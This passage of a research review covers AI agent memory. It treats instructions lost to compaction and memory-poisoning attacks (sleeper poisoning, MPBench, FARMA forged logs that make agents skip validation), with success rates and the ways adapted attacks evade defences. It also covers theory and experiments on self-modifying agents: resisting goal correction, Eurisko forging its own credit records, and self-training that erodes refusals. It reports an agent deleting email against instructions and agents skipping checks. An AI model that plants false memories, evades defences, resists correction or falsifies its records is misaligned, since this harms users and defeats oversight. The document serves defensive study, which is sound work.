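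Zhu and colleagues call errors after a reset undetectable in principle. That goes slightly too far, because an agent with a search tool could look up a stored fact again. But the agent has no reason to doubt its notes. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing each fact with a pointer to the evidence behind it, so that the agent can recheck it later.

A pointer would help less with a lost instruction, because the evidence for an instruction is the message containing it. A program would have to keep that message, and the agent would have to look for it, but an agent that doesn't know it has lost a rule has little reason to search. Salle and colleagues saved the whole record to a file and gave the file's location in the summary, but this did not improve task scores.

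Restarting from the original question protects any rule stated in it. Chen likewise found no violations with a method that always kept the oldest message, which contained the rule. Neither method would necessarily have protected Yue's instruction, because she gave it while the agent was already working on other accounts.

### Pinned instructions

A more general remedy is to pin the rule: the program stores it outside the conversation and inserts it word for word after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, pinning took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only part of the conversation, so pinning did not make them needlessly cautious.

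Pinning works only if someone or something recognises which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and add lasting instructions to a separate list. More than 90% of the constraints survived. On two-choice questions about what to do next, models chose the option that respected the constraint 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction, barely better than guessing.

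This method might have missed Yue's instruction. The small model is supposed to record an instruction only if it would clearly still apply when the user asks about something unrelated several messages later, and "Don't action until I tell you to" concerned one job in one inbox. A looser test would catch more instructions like Yue's, but it would also fill the list with expired ones.

After the deletion, Yue's agent said it would add her request as a permanent rule and edited MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. This is a weaker form of pinning, because an agent that can write to the file can presumably also change the rule, and the file would also preserve a false memory planted by an attacker.

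A pinned rule is also only text for the model to interpret. In another of Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 17% when a message falsely claimed to come from the operator and cancelled the pinned rules. Labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced the rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that the operator needs a separate channel that nobody can imitate by writing a message.

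### Permissions outside the model

In Wang and colleagues' re-creation, the deletion tool carried out every request without checking for approval. If the tool had required a confirmation that only the user could give, the agent could not have deleted any emails without it, even if it had lost or ignored the rule in all 100 sessions. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so her agent needed permission to read the inbox but not to delete from it. The refund agent's payment tool could likewise stay locked until the supervisor approved the list.

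Enforcing a rule outside the model works regardless of why the model ignores it, but only if a program can tell whether an action breaks the rule. An operator can enforce ProgramBench's ban on internet use by disconnecting the network, but no simple permission can determine whether the agent's code is original or whether the agent worked the way the user asked. Confirmations also take time, and people who must approve hundreds of small actions may stop reading the requests. It seems sensible to enforce limits on actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, and to keep the rules that a program can't check pinned in the model's context.

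An order to stop must also work independently of the model. Yue sent her messages to the agent in their conversation while it was deleting her email. Ending the agent's processes on the Mac mini worked because it didn't require the agent to read or obey anything.

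## False memories planted in AI assistants

Yue's agent probably lost a genuine instruction by accident, but an attacker can also make an agent store false information that it later treats as its own memory. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. It often begins with prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or file take over a model that reads them. Ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context window, but a false memory can influence conversations weeks later.

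### From demonstrations to real products

The SpAIware demonstrations of 2024 targeted ChatGPT's persistent memory. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack used prompt injection to write hostile entries, and that OpenAI took more than two months to patch the flaw. Among academic attacks, AgentPoison (2024) required the attacker to alter an agent's memory or knowledge base directly, while MINJA (2025) used only ordinary queries, phrased so that the agent stored the attacker's examples itself.

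It is harder to establish how often anyone has used memory poisoning outside the laboratory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists what it calls real-world incidents in Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. The Gemini and Bedrock reports come from security researchers, and a demonstration on a commercial product doesn't show that anyone has attacked its customers. The closest thing to documented use is planting lasting recommendations that make an assistant keep favouring a company or product. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 report on this by Microsoft's Defender security team as evidence that such attacks are practical. This makes commercial misuse credible but doesn't show how many people it has affected.

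### One document and three stages

Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only a document, web page or similar material that a user gives to an assistant, and can't read the assistant's memory or take part in the later conversation. For the attack to work, the assistant must store a false memory about the user, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act differently because of it.

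Suppose the supervisor asks the refund agent to summarise a supplier's catalogue. Hidden text in the catalogue leads the agent to store a false note that she has waived the 30-day limit for that supplier's goods. The summary is accurate, so she notices nothing. Three weeks later, a customer asks about one of those products, and the agent retrieves the note and pays a refund on day 80.

To measure storage, the researchers paired 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories. Five hundred of the memories concerned a user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances and aimed to change what the assistant said. The other 200 aimed to change what an agent did, such as how it handled files. The researchers wanted one reusable wording that would carry any false memory in any document. An automated search repeatedly tested wordings on a small stand-in model,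 with one part proposing them and another explaining why some had failed. The search used none of the 700 test pairs.

The table gives the share of false memories that each model stored when it controlled its own memory. It also gives the share of tests on related topics in which a false memory already in the context window influenced the model.

| Model | Stored: memories about the user | Stored: memories aimed at actions | Used in a related conversation | Used in a related agent task |
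|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

The storage rates depend heavily on the software around the model. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated each company's set-up, including its standing instructions, memory tool and way of presenting an uploaded file, relying partly on leaked copies of the companies' instructions. GPT-5.5's storage rate on 100 test documents was 97% in the imitation of OpenAI's set-up, 3% in Anthropic's and 1% in Google's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 36% in the imitation of Anthropic's set-up to 77% in OpenAI's. The 99.8% figure therefore describes GPT-5.5 in one imitated set-up and should not be read as a property of the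 model.

The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the companies' real websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. These documents had already worked in the laboratory, so the results suggest that the laboratory reconstructions were realistic but don't give a success rate for new documents. The results also measure only whether the assistants stored the false memory.

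Some products leave memory to a separate program, a memory manager, which receives each exchange and selects what to store. In the experiments, the manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before it could be stored. The rate at which false memories about the user were stored fell to 75% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude. The main tests used the most permissive of five managers. When the researchers gave the same exchanges to all five, the overall storage rate ranged from 24.3% to 63.8%.

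For the later stages, the researchers put 400 false memories into the store themselves. They could then compare the models fairly, even though Claude had rarely stored a memory aimed at an action. Each test began a new session without the original document. Half of the tasks concerned a topic related to the false memory.

When a language model chose which memories to retrieve, it picked the false one in 90–98% of related tasks and 3–18% of unrelated ones. Many systems instead search by similarity. They turn each memory and each request into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measure the angle between them:

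sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A system that always returns the five most similar memories will return five even if none is relevant. In these tests, false memories aimed at actions were retrieved in at least 98% of unrelated agent tasks, because they resembled the kind of request people make of agents. An attacker can also reword a false memory to make it more similar to the user's likely requests.

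The widely quoted range of 60–89% describes the last stage, and is the share of related tasks in which an agent performed or attempted the attacker's action once the false memory was in its context. In unrelated tasks, the share was 6–17%. The paper's introduction describes the 60–89% range as a retrieval rate, but the detailed results don't support that. Pulipaka and colleagues think a false memory works best when it looks like useful background, such as a preference or a workflow rule, because the agent can follow it while still doing what the user asked. Across the six models, agents acted on the false memory in 90% of server-administration tests but only 9% of tests about managing social media.

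### Multiplying the stages

None of these percentages is the chance that a poisoned document leads to a harmful action. For that, the three rates have to be multiplied:

E = S × R × U

Pulipaka and colleagues report that, in related agent tasks, GPT-5.4 stored false memories in 81 of 100 attempts. The agent retrieved 73 of those 81 memories (90.1%) in the next task and acted on 63 of the 73 (86.3%). Overall, 63% of attempts led the agent to act on a false memory.

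Results from a single stage of the attack can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the false memories that the researchers placed in its context, but the full attack succeeded in only 3% of related agent tasks because the model had stored only three of the 100 memories. When a language model chose which memories to retrieve, success for the five models with end-to-end figures ranged from 3% to 66% in related agent tasks and from 41% to 74% in related conversations. It never exceeded 5% in unrelated ones. Other retrieval methods were riskier, with success in unrelated agent tasks reaching 11% when every memory was in the context window and an estimated 27.5% with a similarity search.

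These totals are sensitive to the storage rate. In the main results, GPT-5.4's rate is 97% for memories aimed at actions, and using that figure would raise its total from 63% to about 75%. The end-to-end calculation uses only one version of the attack, which may explain its lower rate.

E describes only one later task, but a stored memory can affect many. When a language model chose the memories, GPT-5.4 acted on 3 of the 79 false memories it had stored before unrelated agent tasks, or 3.8%. Over 20 such tasks, the chance of at least one harmful action would be 1 − 0.962²⁰, or about 54%, if the tasks were independent. They probably aren't, since a false memory that applies to one unrelated task is likely to apply to others, and some may never come up. Still, a low risk per conversation can add up if the user talks to the assistant every day.

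### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues looked more broadly at how hostile text reaches an agent's memory. They identify four "write channels", which differ in what prompts the agent to save something and in what determines the content:

- **An explicit instruction.** The agent saves what some text tells it to save.
- **A standing policy.** The agent's instructions tell it to keep anything relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
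- **Compaction.** The agent summarises a long session and saves the summary.
- **Experience.** The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, or "skill".

Nine structural weaknesses leave these channels open. Two are in the model, which can't reliably tell instructions from data or trace a statement in its context to its source. Two are in the agent's instructions, where the policy on what to remember is vague and the compaction prompt doesn't separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. The other five are in the surrounding system. Nothing checks an entry before storage, all sources share one context window, and an outsider can trigger compaction by supplying long inputs. Nothing inspects a new skill either, and an agent that refines its own skills may build further steps on top of a poisoned one.

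Dash and colleagues then built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks of six kinds and 2,997 harmless examples. The tasks involve files, web pages, email, calendars, Slack messages, code and skills. After each task, a language model checks whether the agent's memory contains the planted instruction, and a follow-up session tests whether that instruction influences the agent. They tried the attacks on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, both running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

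The follow-up rate covers only attacks that had already stored something, so multiplying it by the storage rate gives the share of all attacks that succeeded in both steps. The table includes these products.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and later used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and later used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
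| A command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreement | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| A claim repeated until compaction treats it as important | 45% | 5% | 85% | 60% |
| A plausible false fact, with no command | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| An invented record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| A harmful step in a task that becomes a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 36% |

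The same model ran both agents, so the large gap must come from their design. Hermes saves memories more freely and copies its persistent memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session. Dash and colleagues report that OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent calls a search tool, but Pulipaka and colleagues report that it loads every memory into context, so the details evidently vary with the set-up. Storing and recalling more may make an agent better at long jobs, but it also gives an attacker more opportunities.

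Compaction, which probably dropped the rule that Yue had stated once, can also preserve a false claim that an attacker states ten times.

The benchmark has limits that affect the exact figures. It tests one model, and for email, Slack and web pages, it pastes the hostile text beside the user's request with a warning to the agent that the text is untrusted external data. That warning could make the attacks look weaker than they would be in normal use, although the agent always receives the hostile text, which could make them look stronger. Neither study tested an attacker who returns with several documents over time.

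### Forging an agent's record of its own reasoning

The false memories described so far concern the user or the outside world, but Karamchandani and colleagues attacked an agent's record of its own past thoughts and actions. Some agents keep a log of past decisions and consult it to avoid repeating work. If the log contains a false entry marking a safety check as complete, the agent may skip the check.

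One of their test agents is supposed to validate patient records before importing them into a clinical database. The attack, FARMA, adds forged entries to the agent's log that show the records as already validated by other systems. The entries contain no instruction to skip anything, so a filter for words such as "skip" or "bypass" doesn't catch them. In the refund shop, a forged entry might show that warehouse staff have already inspected all returns from a certain carrier.

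FARMA begins with three such entries, then adds more in repeated cycles (ten cycles in the main experiments). Each new entry cites the earlier ones as an established record. The repetition makes the forged entries more likely to appear in a search and the practice look well tested. It also defeats A-MemGuard, a defence that compares an agent's memories and discards those that disagree with the majority. The majority vote among three copies of the refund limit relied on the copies being damaged independently, but here a single attacker writes all the entries that agree.

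The researchers ran each task once with an empty memory and once with the forged log. They counted the attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second. On the health-records agent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Neither a keyword filter nor A-MemGuard reduced the success rate.

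FARMA assumes a much more powerful attacker than sleeper memory poisoning does. The attacker must already be able to write to the agent's memory, perhaps through a compromised plug-in, a memory shared by several agents, or an insider's access, and can mark forged entries as the agent's own verified work. The 100% result is therefore little evidence of how easily an outsider could gain that access, but it shows how far an agent may trust its own log after someone has altered it, even when it still has instructions to validate the data.

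### When genuine memories and other evidence help

Researchers test many attacks on a nearly empty memory, which makes the attacks look stronger than they may be in practice. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the MINJA attack in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. Earlier work under ideal conditions had reported that MINJA stored its examples more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim 70% of the time. In experiments with health-records agents, Sunil and colleagues found that genuine memories already in the store made the attack much less effective.

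Pulipaka and colleagues found almost no such protection at the storage stage. They included a set of harmless existing memories in half of their test cases. Averaged over several attacks and defences, GPT-5.4 stored 38.8% of false memories about the user without the harmless memories and 39.7% with them. When Gemini was used with a separate memory manager, adding the harmless memories raised its rate from 19% to 39%, for reasons the researchers couldn't isolate.

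The two findings are compatible if genuine memories help mainly by competing with the false one later. MINJA plants examples for the agent to imitate, and a store full of sound examples of the same work gives the agent better ones to imitate. A memory about a user's favourite recipes does not compete with a false memory about where to send files. In Pulipaka and colleagues' similarity searches, the false memory was among the top five results in at least 90% of related tasks, even though the store held 40–60 memories. Hillel and colleagues similarly found that ordinary votes on other subjects did little to counteract poisoned votes.

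Evidence available during a task can also weaken the effect of a false memory. Karamchandani and colleagues tried FARMA with GPT-4o-mini on a question-answering agent and an online shopping agent. It succeeded in 52% and 48% of trials, respectively, about half its rate on the health-records agent. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages to consult, and the shopping agent had three product listings. The health-records agent had only its log and a choice between importing the data directly and validating or rejecting it. The researchers attribute the difference to this competing evidence. That is plausible, but the agents also did different jobs, and the researchers did not repeat the health-records test with competing evidence added.

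A success rate of about half is still poor protection. The agents could see relevant evidence and often followed the forged record anyway. Requiring them to check would be safer. The refund agent, for example, can look up the delivery date in the order system each time instead of relying on its notes, though this repeats work that its memory was supposed to save. Many false memories also can't be checked against a database, such as those about a user's preferences, which only the user can confirm.

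### Warnings, scanners and their false alarms

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save anything merely because a document asks it to. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a short warning of this kind, both alone and with markers labelling each document as untrusted. They also tested a longer rule that an automated search had refined against attacks. They then let the attacker adapt by repeating its search for attack wordings with the defence switched on. The table shows how often each model stored false memories about the user.

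| Model | No defence | Short warning | Refined rule | Refined rule, adapted attack | Warning and markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
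| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

The short warning eliminated the attack on Gemini but barely affected GPT-5.4. The refined rule did far better until the attacker adapted. Kimi's 3.0% in the last column also understates the risk. In a separate test of the markers alone, it stored 3% of the false memories when the hostile text came at the end of a document but 58% when it came in the middle.

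These rules did little harm to ordinary use. The researchers asked the models to remember 70 harmless facts under both the short warning and the refined rule. The models saved something in all but one of 840 tests, and the saved text matched the request 95% of the time. Some errors were small accidental corruptions, as when DeepSeek replaced "User" with an invented name. The researchers didn't run the test without a defence, so it's unclear whether the rules caused any of the errors. None of the requests involved a document, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user does want the assistant to remember something from a file.

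Scanning a document before the assistant reads it can work well against conspicuous attacks. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-26B, a small open model from Google, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and raised no false alarms on harmless ones. It also located the malicious passage about 96–99% of the time, so a program could remove it and keep the rest of the document. But the attacks came from 20 fixed templates, and no attacker tried to evade the scanner.

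Dash and colleagues got much worse results from four existing detectors for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often (53%) than attacks (23%). Much of the weakness came from attacks that resembled ordinary facts or records. PromptArmor caught only 42.5% of these, compared with 84% of attacks that contained explicit signs, such as a command to remember something. A false statement about company policy may look exactly like a true one, so a detector can't tell them apart from the text alone.

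Retraining didn't solve this. After retraining, PIGuard detected 47% of the inconspicuous attacks, up from 18%, but it detected only 48% of the obvious ones, down from 52%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%.

Even a 1% rate of false alarms can be a burden, because most documents are harmless. If an office processed 100,000 documents and 100 were poisoned, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the poisoned ones and flag 999 harmless ones. About 94% of its alarms would be false, so staff who investigated every alarm would soon expect to find nothing.

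Other defences inspect the memory entry instead of the document. Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL to detect forged reasoning. Its main component looks for five signs, including claims of more past runs than the memory contains, stock phrases about established practice, and implausibly perfect records. It gives each sign a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and combines them:

F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

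SENTINEL rejects the entry if F exceeds 0.5. It reduced FARMA's success rate on the health-records agent from 100% to 0% and rejected none of 326 genuine log entries, though with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.9%. It adds less than a millisecond to each write.

Under this scoring, an attacker could get through by rewording an entry to remove some of the signs. An entry that shows three signs at full strength scores 0.6 and fails, but removing one lowers the score to 0.4. Karamchandani and colleagues also took some of the stock phrases from FARMA's own templates, so a good result against those templates is unsurprising. In a preliminary test, SENTINEL's main component gave no significant protection against an attack reworded to take account of SENTINEL's patterns.

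Sunil and colleagues found a related problem with trust scores for memories. A strict threshold could block every entry, including genuine ones, while a lenient one let subtle attacks through. No single threshold is likely to suit both an agent that needs to learn quickly and one that handles medical records.

Dash and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may store and recording where each entry came from. OpenClaw's lower rates suggest that a cautious design helps, but they don't isolate the effect of its policy on what to save. Recording the source helps only if the attacker can't write the record, and FARMA's forged entries were labeled as coming from the agent. The program that saves a memory should set the label itself, based on the channel the text came through. Even an accurately labeled memory can be false, as a later section discusses.

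Pulipaka and colleagues didn't systematically test letting users review, correct or delete memories. This is an important omission because users are the people most likely to recognise false claims about their own preferences. A confirmation screen would have shown the supervisor the note about the waived limit before the agent stored it, but it would help only if she kept reading such screens. If she missed the note, a locked payment tool would still stop the refund on day 80. But no permission setting can stop a false preference from influencing an assistant's advice, because the user has authorised the assistant to give advice.

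## Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and code

An agent can acquire a harmful memory or tool even when no one attacks it. Many agents now write their own notes, build their own tools and retrain their own models, and any of these changes can weaken a constraint while improving the agent's work. Years before such agents existed, theorists had reached the more reassuring conclusion that a sufficiently rational agent would protect its goals, because it would judge every change to itself by the goals it already had.

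### Why a rational agent would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). An agent that makes its algorithms faster benefits from then on, but if it changes its goals by mistake, the harm lasts just as long, because everything it does afterwards serves the wrong goals. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. If the agent could foresee either change, it would try to prevent it.

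The argument treats the agent as maximising a utility function, which scores each outcome by its desirability. Omohundro expects capable systems to become more like this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all its money travelling in circles. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that this reasoning tacitly assumes the benefit of being harder to exploit outweighs what the agent loses by becoming a strict maximiser, which might include some of its values or its cooperation with others.

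*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. It predicts that systems will store their data redundantly with error detection, build defences against intrusion and learn to detect deception. The motive to protect the utility function would thus produce safeguards against both accidents and attacks, which Crowder and colleagues treated separately. The prediction has limits, since *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that is present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

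Omohundro also lists exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage if it expects never to need that part. It might add a desire for revenge and reveal it to a rival, because a threat deters better if the agent really would carry it out. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and one facing destruction might give up some of its goals to save the rest. In most of these cases, the agent changes its goals to serve its current ones.

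Goal protection differs from integrity, however, because integrity depends on whether a change is authorised. Omohundro's main example is a robot that values only winning at chess. It would resist its owner as firmly as an intruder if either tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

### Judging a change by present or future goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and found conditions under which it fails. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses either its next utility function or its next policy, the rule by which it picks actions. It values a choice at step t as

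Q = E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ u(hₖ)]

Here hₖ is everything the agent has done and observed up to step k, and the sum runs over every step from t onwards. The utility function u scores each history between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. E is the average over the futures the agent considers possible. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that differ in whether they use their present or future utility function for u, and whether they expect self-modification to affect their later actions.

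As an example with invented numbers, suppose the refund agent has ten cases left and its goal gives it 1 point for each correct decision. It usually gets eight right. A software bug lets it replace this goal with one that gives it 1 point for every case, whatever it decides. After that change, it would have no reason to check anything and would get about five right.

| Agent | How it judges the future | Expected score if the goal stays | Expected score if it replaces the goal | Choice |
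|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 8 | 10 | Replaces the goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for changes in how it will act | 8 | 5 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of the result in each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal choice in every situation. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep collecting its score. An ignorant agent has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and may therefore damage itself by accident.

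The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose the agent's first policy always makes the best available choice. It would not select a successor that would act worse in some situation the successor might meet, because that would lower the value of the present choice. The same reasoning applies to the successor's choice, and so on. A realistic agent can still change itself. For example, it would accept a quicker way of checking delivery dates if its decisions stayed equally good.

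This guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices could lead to, so a successor might act badly in others. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and that its original goal was right. If the goal was wrong, a realistic agent will resist attempts to fix it. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal from people has a reason to stop learning, because further learning may change its current goal. A refund agent of this kind might refuse to learn from the supervisor's corrections.

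### Eurisko and altered records

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, could change its own goals and its rules for making discoveries. Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find in the morning that it had shut itself off. Eurisko had changed its rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing. Eurisko resembles the hedonistic agent in that it evaluated its inactivity by a standard it had just written.

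In another run, Eurisko produced a rule that searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them. It earned a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for every success. This made Eurisko's record of which rules had been useful false without changing its goal of finding useful rules.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this kind of tampering. A realistic chess agent would not rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Omohundro thinks the solution is to define utility by events in the world instead of a stored count, but Yampolskiy considers the problem unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. He cites Orseau and Ring's theoretical work on several idealised agents. They found that a reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to maximise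 a reward it receives as part of its observations, would use a device that let it fake those observations. An agent that sought only to preserve its own code would never modify itself, while goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents would do so under pressure from their environment.

Everitt and colleagues' model cannot represent a forged or missing memory, because the agent has the complete history of its actions and observations at every step. The model also leaves out changes made by someone other than the agent. For those, Everitt and colleagues refer readers to a 2012 model by Orseau and Ring in which the environment can alter the agent.

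Lenat fixed Eurisko by separating the code that scored its work from the code it could modify. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems but thinks a far more capable one might get around the separation or persuade someone to remove it. He is also sceptical of letting an agent edit its reward temporarily and then resetting it, because the agent could make the same edit again.

### Small errors in choosing a successor

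Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the best available choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this assumption. Their agent may fall short of the best possible total value, as judged at the start, by up to a small amount ε. They show that the expected value it loses from step t onwards can be as large as

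min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

up to a factor of at most γ. The first term follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so the agent stays within its permitted error as long as δ is no more than ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The second term, 1/(1 − γ), is all the value there is to lose.

If γ = 0.9, the greatest possible value is 10. With a permitted error of ε = 0.01, the agent could choose a successor that decides perfectly for 66 steps and gets everything wrong from step 67 onwards. Measured from the start, this failure reduces value by 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within ε. But anyone who depends on the agent at step 67 loses the full value of 10. If the agent discounts the future more heavily, the possible loss grows faster.

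Mistaken knowledge has a milder effect. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly but scores each step by a utility function that is wrong by up to ε. It loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in this example, however often it modifies itself. It never chooses a successor that is worse by its own nearly correct standard, so the errors don't accumulate. Tětek and colleagues find the same for errors in the agent's beliefs about the world and in its discount factor.

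These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this much. They assume the agent can change itself in any way and that no human can correct it. The result matters most when designers care about the distant future but make the agent discount it because planning that far ahead takes too much computation.

### Self-training and the loss of refusals

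Shao and colleagues tested what happens when agents change their own model, memory, tools or workflow. To study changes to the model, they examined systems that had trained on self-generated tasks. In Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. AgentGen generates environments with planning tasks, then uses both to train an agent.

Every model that had trained on its own data became less safe. To see how this happened, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights each and tested them on harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, unlike the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment.

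Some of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which normally haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. AgentGen started from a model that had this training, so it is better evidence that self-training can remove a learned constraint.

The loss is clearer in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks similar to those it has failed. After this practice, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

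### Memories that teach shortcuts

An agent's safety can also decline even if its weights don't change. SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, summarises strategies from past work and uses them in new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through a set of software problems three times. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without the strategies in its context window.

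The refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other 25% of cases with the strategies, the agent apparently neither refused nor produced what was requested. The main comparison has no control with unrelated text of the same length, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the strategies themselves rather than the longer context.

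Shao and colleagues also built 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Without any memory, no tested model gave an unsafe answer. In more than 60% of cases with the histories in context, leading models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. In a medical case, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to somebody who had been shot.

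Like GPT-4o, which learned from users' votes, these agents had learned a poor substitute for their goal, but they learned it from examples in the context window, without retraining. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, so general ability did not reliably protect against the problem. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories for these cases by hand, so the percentages measure how strongly a misleading record can influence an agent, but not how often an agent would accumulate one.

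They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with the agent that had received a high rating for an unreasonable refund, testing it with ten requests after every ten rounds. It stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. The self-trained models declined slowly, and the difference makes sense because a training step changes the weights slightly, while a single note can give an agent an entirely new rule. However, each test had only ten requests, so a few changed answers would look like a collapse.

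### Reused tools and a search for better workflows

Some agents write a program to solve one problem and keep it as a tool for later. Shao and colleagues tested the risks of this with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and gave the agent a reason to build a tool. The second was similar but needed more care. For example, the archive might contain a file designed to overwrite something important.

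Across eight models, the agent acted unsafely on the second task in an average of 65.5% of cases, from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. The tool had a security flaw in about half of these failures, while in the rest the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, so its own low rate may be less reliable.

A tool can become unsafe without changing when an agent uses it on a different kind of data. In one example, an agent wrote a program that removed names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient when combined. Comparing the program with the original version would not have revealed the problem.

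Agents were even worse at rejecting tools from elsewhere. Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The best model refused 7.28% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused 0.27%. The attack relied on the agents' normal way of improving themselves, so it combines malicious and self-produced corruption.

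The workflow experiment involved no malicious input while the system was changing. A program called AFlow searched for the sequence of steps that let Qwen2.5-72B solve the most coding problems. The initial sequence made a single attempt at each problem, and the final one made three independent attempts and then combined them into one answer. Shao and colleagues then tested the system with requests for harmful programs. It refused 5.6% of them, down from 36.3% before the search, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

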